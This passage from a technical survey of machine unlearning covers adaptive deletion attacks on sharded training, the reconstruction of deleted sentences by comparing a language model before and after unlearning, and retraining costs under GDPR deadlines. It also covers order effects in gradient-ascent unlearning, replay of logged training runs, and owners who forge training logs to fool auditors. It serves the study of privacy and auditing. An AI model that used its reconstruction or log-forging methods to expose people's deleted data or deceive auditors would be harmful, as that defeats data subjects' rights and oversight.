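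Carol, whose record is unrelated to Ann's and Ben's, asks for deletion only if she sees two votes. SISA removes her record and leaves theirs in place, so the updated model always shows two votes. Retraining from scratch without Carol's record would reassign the remaining records and show two votes only half the time. SISA therefore fails the robust version of Ginart and colleagues' definition, even though no trace of Carol's record remains in either lookup table.

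The difference can be much larger. Suppose there are 200 pairs of duplicates, and someone uses the model to identify every pair split between shards, then requests the deletion of those pairs. About 100 pairs remain, each with both copies in the same shard. A fresh assignment would produce that outcome with probability $2^{-100}$.

One remedy is to fix every random choice in advance, including the seeds and a rule that assigns each record to a shard regardless of what else is in the dataset. Retraining can then produce only one result for any retained dataset, and SISA reproduces it bit for bit no matter how people chose which records to delete. This requires hardware and software that repeat a computation exactly.

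Gupta and colleagues instead apply differential privacy to the random choices rather than to people's records, so that the published results reveal little about choices such as the assignment to shards. In the example, the operator could add random noise to the vote counts. Carol could then hardly tell one vote from two, so her decision would barely depend on the assignment.

If an algorithm hides its random choices in this way and handles non-adaptive requests correctly, it provably handles adaptive ones too, up to a small error. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. Each new release leaks a little more information about the random choices, so the operator has to retrain the whole ensemble once the total leakage reaches an agreed limit. The constants in the bounds are weak, which limits the method's practical use.

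*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) shows that even a method that meets Gupta and colleagues' standard can reveal what a deleted record contained. The leak comes from later requests that depend on that record. In an example adapted from Cohen and colleagues, Ann, Ben and Carol each have a message on a public noticeboard. Someone requests the deletion of Ann's message, then of Ben's if Ann's mentioned him, or of Carol's if it didn't. The board is then exactly what it would be if the deleted messages had never existed, but a person who knows this rule and never saw Ann's message can work out whether it mentioned Ben by checking whether his message or Carol's is missing.

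Chourasia and Shah's remedy is to apply differential privacy to the records themselves. Cohen and colleagues object that this rules out simple services such as exact totals and noticeboards, whose purpose is to publish what people contribute.

### Comparing models from before and after a deletion

An observer who has both the old and new models can compare them. In the ridge regression example, subtracting the new sums from the old ones revealed the deleted record, although the update was exact. SISA can make such comparisons easier if the operator publishes the weights. After one deletion, 19 of the 20 sub-models are unchanged, so the observer needs to study only the one that trained on the deleted record. That sub-model had a twentieth of the data, so each record probably influenced it more than it would have influenced a single large network.

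Repeated deletions can also reveal information about people who never requested deletion. Cohen and colleagues describe a statistic that counts the numbers from 1 to $n$ whose frequency in the dataset leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. Adding or removing one record changes the count by at most 1, so a little random noise makes a single release differentially private.

Suppose an attacker has contributed three copies of the number 17 and wants to know whether anyone else's record is a 17. For simplicity, assume at most one other person has it. The dataset contains three or four copies, so 17 doesn't count towards the statistic. The attacker then deletes two copies. If nobody else has a 17, one copy remains and the statistic stays the same, but if someone does, two copies remain and the statistic rises by 1.

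Noise hides a change of 1, so the attacker tests many numbers together in different combinations and solves for the individual answers. This works because the releases aren't private as a set, even though each one is private by itself. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a more elaborate task, an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The attack works against any algorithm that solves the task afresh after each deletion, including retraining from scratch.

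Those results concern tasks designed to demonstrate the leak. *TRACE* (2026) measures it on language models, with an attack that reconstructs deleted sentences by comparing the model before and after unlearning. The attack first lists the tokens (words or parts of words) whose stored vectors changed. It then assembles them into sentences that are much more probable under the old model than under the new one. The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the deleted text.

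The main experiments test the attack on heuristic unlearning, but one experiment compares heuristic unlearning with exact retraining. The researchers fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on news sentences and removed eight of them at a time. When they used a heuristic method that lowers the probability of the unwanted text, the attack recovered 51.25% of the deleted sentences word for word, or 27.5% if the attacker could see only the models' output probabilities. When they instead repeated the fine-tuning without the deleted sentences, the attack recovered 5%.

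The lower of the two heuristic figures is probably the fairer comparison, because retraining changes the vectors of many unrelated tokens, so an attacker can't use the changes to make a short list. The experiment was also small. If it used ten batches of eight, as the main experiments did, 5% is four sentences out of 80. The difference between 5% and 27.5% is still large, plausibly because a heuristic update targets the deleted text and leaves a recognisable pattern in the weights, while a separate training run changes many other things too.

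The attack also relies on what the old model had memorised. Longer training before the deletion made the sentences easier to recover, but the length of the unlearning phase had little effect. Operators often keep old models to audit or reverse an update. Destroying the old models protects the deleted text from people with internal access, but not from anyone who has already downloaded one.

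## Why retraining does not fit large, multi-stage training

SISA's largest experiment used 1.3 million photographs. A large language model trains on trillions of tokens, in several stages that each build on the previous one. Retraining it takes weeks on a thousand or more graphics processors (GPUs), and the operator first has to work out which stages the deleted record influenced.

### The price of one retraining

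Researchers usually estimate the arithmetic in a language model's training run as

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. The 6 covers both the forward and backward passes through the network, as *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) explains. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when training computes the gradient.

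*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the initial pretraining of Olmo 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, covered 5.5 trillion tokens, or about $1.06 \times 10^{24}$ operations by the rule. This phase took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 GPU-hours. The whole process, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which would cost 2.75 million dollars at 2 dollars per GPU-hour. This estimate covers running a settled recipe once and excludes most of the research that produced the recipe.

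Other open models cost from a fifth of that to several times as much. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a total of about 250,000 GPU-hours and 500,000 euros. For the Swiss model Apertus 70B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, close to the $6.74 \times 10^{24}$ that its developers estimate in *Apertus* (2025). The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours, which would cost 12 million dollars at Olmo's price per GPU-hour. Comparable figures are scarce. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 model releases against a transparency index, and only two met the index's requirements for disclosing the compute used in final training.

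### Requests arrive faster than models can train

Many companies could afford 2.75 million dollars once. But under the GDPR, an organisation has one month to tell a person what it has done about an erasure request. It can extend this by two months if the complexity and number of requests require it. The following calculation assumes that the operator must remove the record from the model itself, or chooses to.

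Suppose people requested deletion from Olmo 3 32B as often as they withdrew from UK Biobank, about 80 times a year. Retraining after every request would cost $220 million a year and occupy about 12 clusters of 1,024 GPUs each continuously. Every new model would already be out of date when its training finished, because about 12 more requests would arrive during the 56 days of training.

Batching reduces the cost, but a 56-day run can't meet a one-month deadline. With the full extension, the operator has about 91 days, so a request can wait at most 35 days for the next run to start. The operator therefore needs ten or eleven overlapping runs a year, at a cost of about 29 million dollars. Using more GPUs would shorten each run without reducing the GPU-hours. The deadline determines the cost, and the number of requests hardly matters, since a batch costs the same whether it contains one record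 or ten thousand.

Frequent retraining also causes problems for a model's users. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI model disgorgement* that a retrained model may behave quite differently from the old one, and that even retraining on the same data can change behaviour enough to disrupt software built on the model. They conclude that frequent retraining would make most large machine-learning systems "essentially unusable".

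Some operators can't retrain, whatever their budget, because they don't have all the training data. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, note that model owners often no longer have the complete data. Companies that build on someone else's model may never have had it. Ul Islam and Zaman class 27 releases as open-weight, meaning that the public can download the parameters but has limited access to the rest. None of the 27 met the index's requirements for replicable data or access to the training code.

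### Waiting for the next model

Developers replace their models regularly anyway, so they could remove the records requested for deletion before the next training run. This costs almost nothing extra, and users expect a new release to behave differently. The deletion is exact if the developer trains the new model from scratch on the filtered data.

The disadvantage is the delay. Suppose a developer fixes the training data once a year and then trains for 56 days. Someone who requests deletion just after that date waits almost 14 months for a model without their record, and the average wait is about eight months. At 80 requests a year, about 52 people would be waiting at any time. The developer can filter the current model's output in the meantime. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls this behavioural suppression and distinguishes it from removal,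 because the record's influence stays in the model and may be recoverable.

The next model may also start from the old one's weights. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to Apertus, released about a year after the original. Its developers apply website owners' opt-outs retroactively, so if an owner blocks crawlers this year, they also exclude earlier copies of the owner's pages. But this filter applies to the data for the new training, which starts from the Apertus 1.0 weights. If a page was in the original data and its owner has since opted out, the new data excludes it, but it still influenced those starting weights.

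Developers can save compute by continuing from old weights. Continued pretraining of the two Apertus 1.5 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, took roughly 2 million GPU-hours, a third of what the original 70B run alone had used. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B came from 21 more days of reinforcement learning on an existing model. A yearly release schedule therefore guarantees yearly deletion only if the developer commits to training each release from scratch.

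Old versions can also remain in use after the new one is released. Apertus users agree to a policy before downloading the weights, and the developers can send them updates through the same system. They can use it to announce a replacement, but they can't delete the copies that people already have.

### Sharding the pretraining data

With SISA, an operator could retrain on one shard in a fraction of the time, which would make the legal deadline much easier to meet. If the operator split Olmo's 5.5 trillion tokens into 20 shards and trained a separate 32-billion-parameter model on each, the initial training would take the same total computation as before, because each model would process a twentieth of the data. Repeating pretraining for one shard would cost about $100,000 instead of $2 million.

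Scaling laws indicate how much quality this would sacrifice. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. The best known, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 alongside their Chinchilla model, is

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

Here $L$ is the average loss in predicting the next token. The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and the other two are the added loss from limited model size and limited data.

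| Model | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, all 5.5 trillion tokens | 0.109 | 0.111 | 1.910 |
| 32 billion parameters, one of 20 shards | 0.109 | 0.257 | 2.056 |
| 2.6 billion parameters, all 5.5 trillion tokens | 0.256 | 0.111 | 2.057 |

By this estimate, each sub-model would predict text about as well as a single model a twelfth of its size that had trained on everything. The figures are only a rough guide, because the formula's constants depend on the type of text and the tokens used, and 5.5 trillion tokens is far beyond the data behind the formula. Averaging the sub-models' predictions would recover some of the lost performance, as it did for SISA on ImageNet, but the formula describes single models and doesn't predict how much. Averaging would also require the operator to run all 20 models, with 640 billion parameters in total,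 for every token of output.

The saving also disappears when many requests arrive together. Olmo's developers had 9.7 billion web documents left after removing duplicates. If requests concerned one document in a million, the rate Bourtoule and colleagues took from Google's experience, developers would have to delete about 9,700 documents. A batch of that size would affect all 20 shards, and almost certainly more than 990 if there were 1,000.

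### Following one record through the pipeline

Sharding works only if the operator knows everywhere a record has gone. Suppose a woman describes her illness in a public forum post that two other websites copy. She later asks a developer to delete the post from a model built the way Olmo 3 was.

The post first has an effect before training, during deduplication. Olmo's developers removed exact copies of web pages, which cut the collection from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents. They then grouped near-copies and kept only the most recently crawled document in each group. If the woman's post was crawled last, it went into the training data and the two copies did not.

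The developer deletes her post from the raw collection and repeats the process. The most recent remaining copy takes its place, and the new model trains on almost the same text. This is still exact unlearning, because removing duplicates is part of the learning algorithm $A$. If the developer deletes the post only from the finished training data, the text is gone, but the data are no longer what $A$ would have selected. To remove the text and keep the unlearning exact, the forget set has to include every copy, and the woman may not know where they all are.

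A record can also influence which other documents the model is trained on. Olmo's developers trained a classifier to score the quality of web pages, with chatbot conversations among its examples of good text. They discarded low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones up to seven times. They also trained many small trial models to decide how much of each topic to include. If the record was among the classifier's examples or in a trial model's data, strictly exact unlearning requires repeating these steps, just as deleting a sample from Zozzle required selecting its features again.

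After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve particular skills. About 6% of them came from Reddit To Flashcards, a synthetic set of questions and answers generated from forum material. If the woman's post was a source for one of these questions, a search for her original wording might not find it. The developer would need a record of which post each question came from.

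The next stages turn the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, it learns from example requests and answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. These answers depend on the weights from the earlier stages. A retrained base model would produce different answers to learn from, so the developer can't simply reapply the old changes to the new weights.

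| What the developer built | How the post may have influenced it | What exact deletion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training collection | It contains the post or determined which copy to keep | Remove the post and repeat the removal of duplicates |
| Filters and topic proportions | The post was in the data used to set them | Set them again and reselect the training data |
| Base model | It trained on the post, perhaps several times | Repeat pretraining |
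| Synthetic questions | Another model wrote them from the post | Remove them and repeat midtraining |
| Assistant model | It started from the base model's weights | Repeat instruction tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Distilled models | They learned from the assistant's answers | Generate new answers and retrain |

The earlier a record enters training, the more stages the developer has to repeat to remove it. For EngGPT2, pretraining took about 235,000 GPU-hours and the final tuning stages about 4,000. If a record appeared only in final tuning, repeating those stages would cost around 8,000 euros, less than 2% of the full price. Achille and colleagues suggest training last on the records that people are most likely to want deleted, but they acknowledge that developers often can't identify these records. Repeating only the later stages also requires a checkpoint from before the record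 appeared. The Apertus developers keep complete checkpoints only at the boundaries between phases, because the optimiser's state accounts for roughly 90% of a checkpoint's size.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, carries the problem to other organisations. Removing sensitive wording from that output may not stop a record from influencing the new model. Apertus 1.5 sometimes says that another company created it, although Xu and colleagues found no such statements in the data they used to tune it. They suspect that it learned to do this from text written by other models, and cite experiments in which a model adopted its teacher's identity even though every mention of that identity had been removed from the data. This explanation is unproven for Apertus, but if it is right, a developer can't rule out a record's influence on a distilled model by searching the training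 text for that record.

Even retraining from scratch might leave the model able to reveal the woman's illness. If a friend mentioned it in another post, or a news site quoted her, those records stay in the data and the new model can learn the fact from them. Alkhatib and colleagues also cite evidence that generative models can reproduce copyrighted material that was never explicitly in their training data. They argue that unlearning should instead guarantee a limit on how often a model produces unwanted output.

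That would be a better goal for someone who mainly fears exposure, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to a company using their data at all. The woman's post may have improved the model even if the model never repeats it.

### Why the order of training matters

Because retraining takes so much compute, many practical methods for language models start from the finished weights and use only the gradients on the records to be deleted (the forget set). Yu and colleagues call these methods local. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by taking steps that increase the loss on those records. Yu and colleagues ask whether a local method can match retraining if it ignores the order in which the model learned its data.

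They prove their main result for linear regression in two stages. Each stage fits a new dataset while keeping the weights near those from the stage before, by minimising

$$\|X\theta - y\|^2 + \mu\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\|^2.$$

Here $X$ contains the inputs, $y$ the targets and $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ the previous weights. This is ridge regression with the penalty centred on the previous weights instead of zero, so the order of the stages affects the final model.

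For example, suppose a model has one weight, which starts at zero. Dataset A is a single record with input 1 and target 2, and dataset B is a single record with input 1 and target 4. With $\mu = 1$, each stage moves the weight halfway to its target. Training on A and then B gives 1 and then 2.5, while training on B and then A gives 2 after both stages. Retraining without B gives 1 in both cases.

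To forget B by gradient ascent with step size $\eta = 0.25$, the operator repeatedly applies

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 2\eta(\theta - 4) = 1.5\,\theta - 2.$$

| Unlearning steps | Trained on A, then B | Trained on B, then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.625 | −0.5 | 1.125 |
| 3 | −1.0625 | −2.75 | 1.6875 |

The second model reaches the correct value after one step, but the first is still at 1.75 and then overshoots. The gap between their weights grows by half at each step because gradient ascent moves a model more when it is already further from the target. Subtracting one weight from the other cancels out the target.

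With many weights, let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the two models after $t$ steps, and let $X_U$ contain the inputs of the $k$ records in the forget set. The same cancellation gives

$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}\,X_U^\top X_U\right)^{t} \Delta_0.$$

The difference grows along the directions that the forget set's inputs span and stays the same in all others. If the data come from continuous distributions, the models differ along the growing directions with probability one. Yu and colleagues prove that, after enough steps, the average squared difference between their predictions on $m$ test inputs is at least

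$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\|P\Delta_0\|^2}{4m}\,(1 + \rho)^{2t}.$$

Here $P\Delta_0$ is the part of the initial difference that lies in the growing directions, $\sigma > 0$ reflects how strongly the test inputs respond to those directions, and $\rho > 0$ is an average growth rate. The bound grows exponentially, so the two models eventually differ too much for both to be close to the same retrained model.

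This failure comes partly from gradient ascent itself. In the example, both weights fall past 1 and continue without limit, so even a single model would end up far from the retrained one if the operator kept going. The order of training adds another problem, because the right number of steps for one model may be wrong for the other.

The theorem also compares both unlearned models with the same retrained model. If the learning algorithm $A$ includes the order of its stages, models with different histories may have different correct retrained models. The distance between those retrained models is fixed, so the exponentially growing difference between the unlearned models still makes at least one of them wrong eventually. After only a few steps, however, a difference between the unlearned models doesn't show that either is wrong.

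### The same effect in language models

Yu and colleagues tested five Llama and Qwen base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on four datasets: general instructions, facts about fictional authors, school mathematics, and refusals to answer unsafe questions. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other datasets stayed in the same order, which gave 20 models. They then tried to remove the refusal data from each model with gradient ascent and two related methods, NPO and SimNPO, that change the loss to make the updates less destructive.

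They measured mathematical ability on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after one pass of gradient ascent over the refusal data.

| Position of the refusal data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +38.7 | −5.2 | +12.1 | +1.8 | +5.9 |
| Second | −7.9 | −9.1 | +19.3 | −0.6 | −7.5 |
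| Third | 0.0 | −14.3 | +18.7 | −18.1 | −22.5 |
| Last | +0.1 | −2.2 | +36.2 | −55.4 | +0.7 |
| Largest difference | 46.6 | 12.1 | 24.1 | 57.2 | 28.4 |

Yu and colleagues describe this as a spread of over 20% in how much accuracy degrades. The spread exceeds 20% for four of the five models, although accuracy rose in some cases. No position was consistently best, so an operator couldn't correct for the order with a simple rule.

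In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals had come last, though Yu and colleagues count only one exception. With gradient ascent on Llama 8B, the average log-probability of refusing fell by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last. In a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the order also affected whether unlearning one wording of an answer suppressed a paraphrase.

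The researchers repeated the main comparison with different random seeds only on small models, because training the larger ones took too much computation. They varied the order only in fine-tuning, so the results don't measure the effect of reordering pretraining data. Most importantly, they compared the unlearned models with one another and not with models retrained without the refusals, so the results show that the outcome depends on the order of training, but not how far any model was from exact deletion.

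Yu and colleagues summarise the impossibility result in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* as a choice among three properties: ignoring the training history, using only forget-set gradients, and matching a retrained model. When training has several stages, a method can have at most two. An operator who wants to match retraining therefore needs the retained data, a record of how training proceeded, or both. The result doesn't apply to retraining from scratch, to methods that use the retained data, or to training designed for later deletion, such as SISA.

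## Replaying a recorded training run without the deleted records

An operator who has the retained data and a record of the training run can return to a point before the deleted records first appeared and repeat the rest of the run without them. SISA does this within a shard. For a single model, with every other setting unchanged, the replay should produce one particular set of weights, which is bit-for-bit exactness. But the operator first has to decide which run to reproduce, because many different runs would count as training on the retained data.

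### One dataset, many possible models

Suppose a model with one parameter, $\theta$, trains on the numbers 2, 9, 4 and 6 in two batches, first 2 and 9, then 4 and 6. The parameter starts at 0, and each batch changes it by 0.2 times the sum of the differences $x - \theta$ over the records $x$ in that batch. The first batch moves $\theta$ to 2.2 and the second moves it to 3.32. Using 0.4 times the average difference would give the same result, because each batch has two records.

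If the operator deletes the 9, the two rules no longer give the same result, and the result also depends on whether the later numbers move up to fill the gap.

| How the operator handles the gap | First batch | Second batch | Final $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it empty, add the differences | 2 | 4 and 6 | 2.24 |
| Leave it empty, average the differences | 2 | 4 and 6 | 2.48 |
| Fill it, add the differences | 2 and 4 | 6 | 2.16 |

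Each run uses 2, 4 and 6 once, in the same order, and each is a legitimate way to train on the retained data.

Training a language model involves more such choices. The learning rate usually follows a schedule over a planned number of updates, so a smaller dataset can change the learning rate at every later step. Removing a record may also change which random numbers the later records receive. Most optimisers store running averages of past gradients, so two runs with equal weights can still diverge at the next step.

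Even with all of this fixed, the order of additions matters, because computers round after each one. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision, where $(10^8 + 10^{-6}) - 10^8$ equals 0 but $10^8 - 10^8 + 10^{-6}$ equals $10^{-6}$. A GPU splits a long sum among many processors and often adds their results in whatever order they finish. In an experiment in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), 1,000 training runs on the same data produced 1,000 different sets of weights, although all reached similar losses.

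Such differences can grow during training. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing one starting weight by the smallest possible amount made the final models vary about as much as other sources of randomness did. A replay that is only close at each step may therefore end far from the run it was meant to reproduce.

### Recording the run and replaying it

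*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) chooses one reference run and records what is needed to reproduce it. The reference run leaves the slots of deleted records empty, sums the losses and keeps everything else as it was in the original run. The recording has to be set up before training, because an ordinary run doesn't save enough information.

Before training starts, the system writes a plan that divides the data into microbatches, groups of records small enough to process at once. The system adds up the gradients from several microbatches before the optimiser updates the weights. For each microbatch, the plan lists the records in order, a random seed, the learning rate, the number of the update it belongs to and whether that update comes immediately after it.

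During training, the system writes a 32-byte log entry for each microbatch:

| Field | Bytes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Tag computed from the record identifiers | 8 | Check that the right records are in the right order |
| Random seed | 8 | Repeat the random choices |
| Learning rate | 4 | Apply the same value |
| Update number | 4 | Keep the place in the run |
| Microbatch length | 2 | Check the shape |
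| Flags | 2 | Mark where an update follows |
| Checksum | 4 | Detect a damaged entry |

The full identifiers are in a separate file. For the largest model tested, the log and this file together took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. Storage therefore depends mainly on how many checkpoints the operator keeps.

A deletion then has five steps:

1. Find the first update that used a deleted record, and load the latest checkpoint from before it, including the optimiser's state.
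2. Make a copy of the training data without the deleted records.
3. Follow the plan from the checkpoint onwards, setting the recorded seed and learning rate for each microbatch.
4. Wherever the plan lists a deleted record, insert a fixed dummy text and give its loss a weight of zero.
5. Add up the weighted losses and update the weights at the recorded points. If a group of microbatches contains only dummies, skip its update.

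The dummies keep every microbatch the same shape, so the GPU can perform the same operations in the same order. For a microbatch containing the records $I_j$, the loss is

$$L_j(\theta) = \sum_{i \in I_j} w_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i),$$

where $w_i$ is 0 for a deleted record and 1 for any other. Because this is a sum, removing a term doesn't rescale the others, as it would in an average.

Skipping empty updates is also a choice. AdamW, the optimiser in these tests, would still change the weights when the gradient is zero, because it uses running averages of earlier gradients and steadily shrinks the weights. Abdullah X notes that keeping the empty updates would define a different, equally possible reference run.

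The proof of exactness compares the replay with a reference run, which Abdullah X calls the oracle. The oracle starts from the same checkpoint, so both runs begin in the same state. It also follows the same plan with the same dummies, but it doesn't use the reduced copy of the data. If the two states are equal before a microbatch, both runs process the same texts with the same seed, learning rate and weights, so a deterministic computation leaves the states equal afterwards. By induction, the final states are equal.

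The argument's main practical assumption is that the software and hardware are deterministic. It also proves equality only with the chosen reference. Someone who had never received the deleted records would probably have written a shorter plan, without gaps and with a different learning-rate schedule. Replay therefore gives $A(D \setminus F)$ only if the learning algorithm $A$ includes a fixed list of slots that stay empty when records are missing. Abdullah X argues only that a claim of exactness has to specify a reference, not that this one is always right.

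The plan still lists the deleted records' identifiers. Ginart and colleagues count saved data as part of the model, so under their definition these identifiers are a trace of the deleted records. Abdullah X suggests replacing the identifiers with keyed pseudonyms if they could reveal who someone is.

### Tests on three language models

Abdullah X tested replay on two sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, and on a small Llama model. The Pythia models trained for one pass on 20,256 passages from Wikipedia. The Llama model trained for five passes on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors.

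| Model | Values compared | Records deleted | Original run | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 162,322,944 | 1,013 (5%) | 370 s | 311 s |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,775,208,960 | 1,013 (5%) | 3,183 s | 3,136 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,498,482,688 | 400 (10%) | 1,723 s | 1,715 s |

In all three cases, the replayed model matched the oracle value for value, and the optimisers' states matched too. The small Pythia model also passed with three other deletion patterns. For this model, Abdullah X compared the oracle with two alternatives trained on the same retained records. One dropped the deleted rows from their microbatches without inserting dummies, and the other repacked the remaining records into new microbatches. The last two columns give the straight-line distance between the oracle's weights and those of each alternative.

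| Records deleted | Share of updates replayed | Distance, rows dropped | Distance, repacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 near the start | 100% | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203 in the middle | 80.3% | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203 late in the run | 40.8% | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013 at random | 100% | 3.24 | 3.19 |

The distance for the replay was zero in every row of the table. Dropping rows should leave the same gradients to sum, so most of the difference in that column probably comes from rounding. This would explain why dropping 20 early records moved the weights almost as far as dropping 1,013 random ones. The distances show that the runs differ, but not that one model is better.

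The tests used only models that had already been pretrained, and the recording began when Abdullah X continued their training on a single GPU. The method could therefore delete a Wikipedia passage from the added training, but not from the original pretraining data. The oracle and the replay also shared most of their code, so both runs could contain the same error, such as a bug that let the dummies affect the weights, and still match.

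The tests also do not show that deletion changed what a model could output. The Llama model's scores on the questions about the 400 deleted records were almost the same before and after deletion. The model may have learned little to begin with, since it gave correct answers about the retained authors an average probability of only 0.165, compared with 0.880 for a publicly released model trained on those authors.

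### How much of the run to repeat

Replay saves time only by skipping the part of the run before the first deleted record. Suppose a run uses $T$ records once each and the $m$ deleted records are at random positions. They divide the other $T - m$ records into $m + 1$ stretches, which have the same average length by symmetry. The first deleted record is therefore at position

$$\frac{T - m}{m + 1} + 1 = \frac{T + 1}{m + 1}$$

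on average. With a checkpoint immediately before it, the expected share of the run to repeat is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(T + 1 - \frac{T + 1}{m + 1}\right) = \frac{T + 1}{T}\cdot\frac{m}{m + 1} \approx \frac{m}{m + 1}.$$

That is 50% for one record, 95.2% for 20 records and 99.9% for the 1,013 records in the Pythia tests. Real checkpoints are further apart, so the operator usually has to start somewhat earlier.

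More passes through the data make the saving smaller still, because each record appears in the first pass. With $E$ passes, the share becomes about

$$1 - \frac{1}{E(m + 1)},$$

which is 90% for a single record in a run of five passes.

The measured times are consistent with this. In the Pythia 2.8B test, the third update used a deleted record, so the replay had to begin at the start. It took 3,136 seconds, 1.5% less than the original run. The oracle made the same updates in 2,979 seconds, so that small saving was within the variation between runs.

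An operator with a single deletion request could expect to save half the computation of retraining, and one whose requests all concern records that appear late in the run could save more. When the requests concern records scattered through the run, replay is hardly faster than starting again, but its result is exactly reproducible.

### Getting the same bits from many GPUs

Abdullah X has not shown that replay works on more than one GPU. Large models train on hundreds or thousands, and *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains why that makes exact repetition harder. The number of GPUs determines where each sum is split, communication software may combine the parts in a different order, and chips from different manufacturers round intermediate results differently. A deletion request may also arrive years after training, when the original cluster no longer exists.

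Developers have made progress on deterministic training for reasons other than unlearning, mainly to find errors. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic code for training a large model on many GPUs with little loss of speed. The slowdown depends on the operation. Qiang and colleagues report that fixing the order of additions in one widely used program slowed its gradient computation for attention by up to 37.9%, and that their better scheduling recovered part of the lost speed.

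Adding numbers in a fixed order gives repeatable results on the same system but not necessarily on another. Rhyner and colleagues make the sums exact, so the order no longer matters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and got identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips. On larger inputs, their method made each training step 11.8% to 60.5% slower than ordinary training in the same 4-bit number format.

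*OPEN-1B* (2026) applies reproducible arithmetic to a complete pretraining run. Its developers published the data, a hash (a short fingerprint) for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat any step, even on a home computer. According to Rhyner and colleagues, such training takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as training in a standard 16-bit format. At that speed, replaying half the run to delete one record would take at least 2.6 times as long as a full ordinary run.

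### What a log can prove

After a replay, the operator can't use the weights to prove to the person who asked for deletion that their record is gone, as Liu's straight-line example showed. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about neural networks and shows that a training log may not be proof either.

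Thudi and colleagues consider a log that contains the checkpoints and the batches used between them. An auditor loads a checkpoint, repeats an update with the listed batch and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Because of rounding, the auditor accepts a small difference $\epsilon$. A dishonest owner can keep the old model and edit the log, replacing each batch that contains the deleted record with another that produces nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

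In the example with numbers, forging can be perfect. The batches (9, 1) and (4, 6) have the same sum, so they change $\theta$ by the same amount whatever the value of $\theta$. An owner who trained on 9 and 1 can write 4 and 6 in the log, and every checkpoint still passes the audit.

For neural networks, Thudi and colleagues use the fact that averages of large batches tend to be similar. If $\sigma^2$ measures how much the updates from single records vary, the average update from a random batch of $b$ records lies within $\epsilon$ of the overall mean with probability at least

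$$1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\epsilon^2}.$$

If two batches each produce an update within $\epsilon$ of the mean, their updates differ by at most $2\epsilon$. The probability that a batch falls within this range approaches 1 as the batch size $b$ grows, so an owner who can choose $b$ and collect unlimited data can eventually forge a log to within any tolerance above zero. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither a model nor its log can define unlearning for this kind of training, so an outside party has to check that the owner followed the right procedure.

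They also forged updates in practice for a small network trained on MNIST. They drew many random batches without the deleted image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original update. With batches of 1,000 images, the two updates differed by about $10^{-6}$.

Whether an auditor would notice the forgery depends on how much honest repetitions of the training differ. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this for a similar network in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. The difference was zero with deterministic settings and the same hardware and software, and about $10^{-6}$ between two types of GPU. A forgery as close as the one above would therefore fail on the original type of GPU but might pass on another.

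Suliman and colleagues found that existing forgeries that replaced a whole batch usually produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than honest repetition did. But hiding one person's record requires replacing only one item in each batch that used it. With batches of 100 and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, the error from such a forgery was at most about ten times that of honest repetition.

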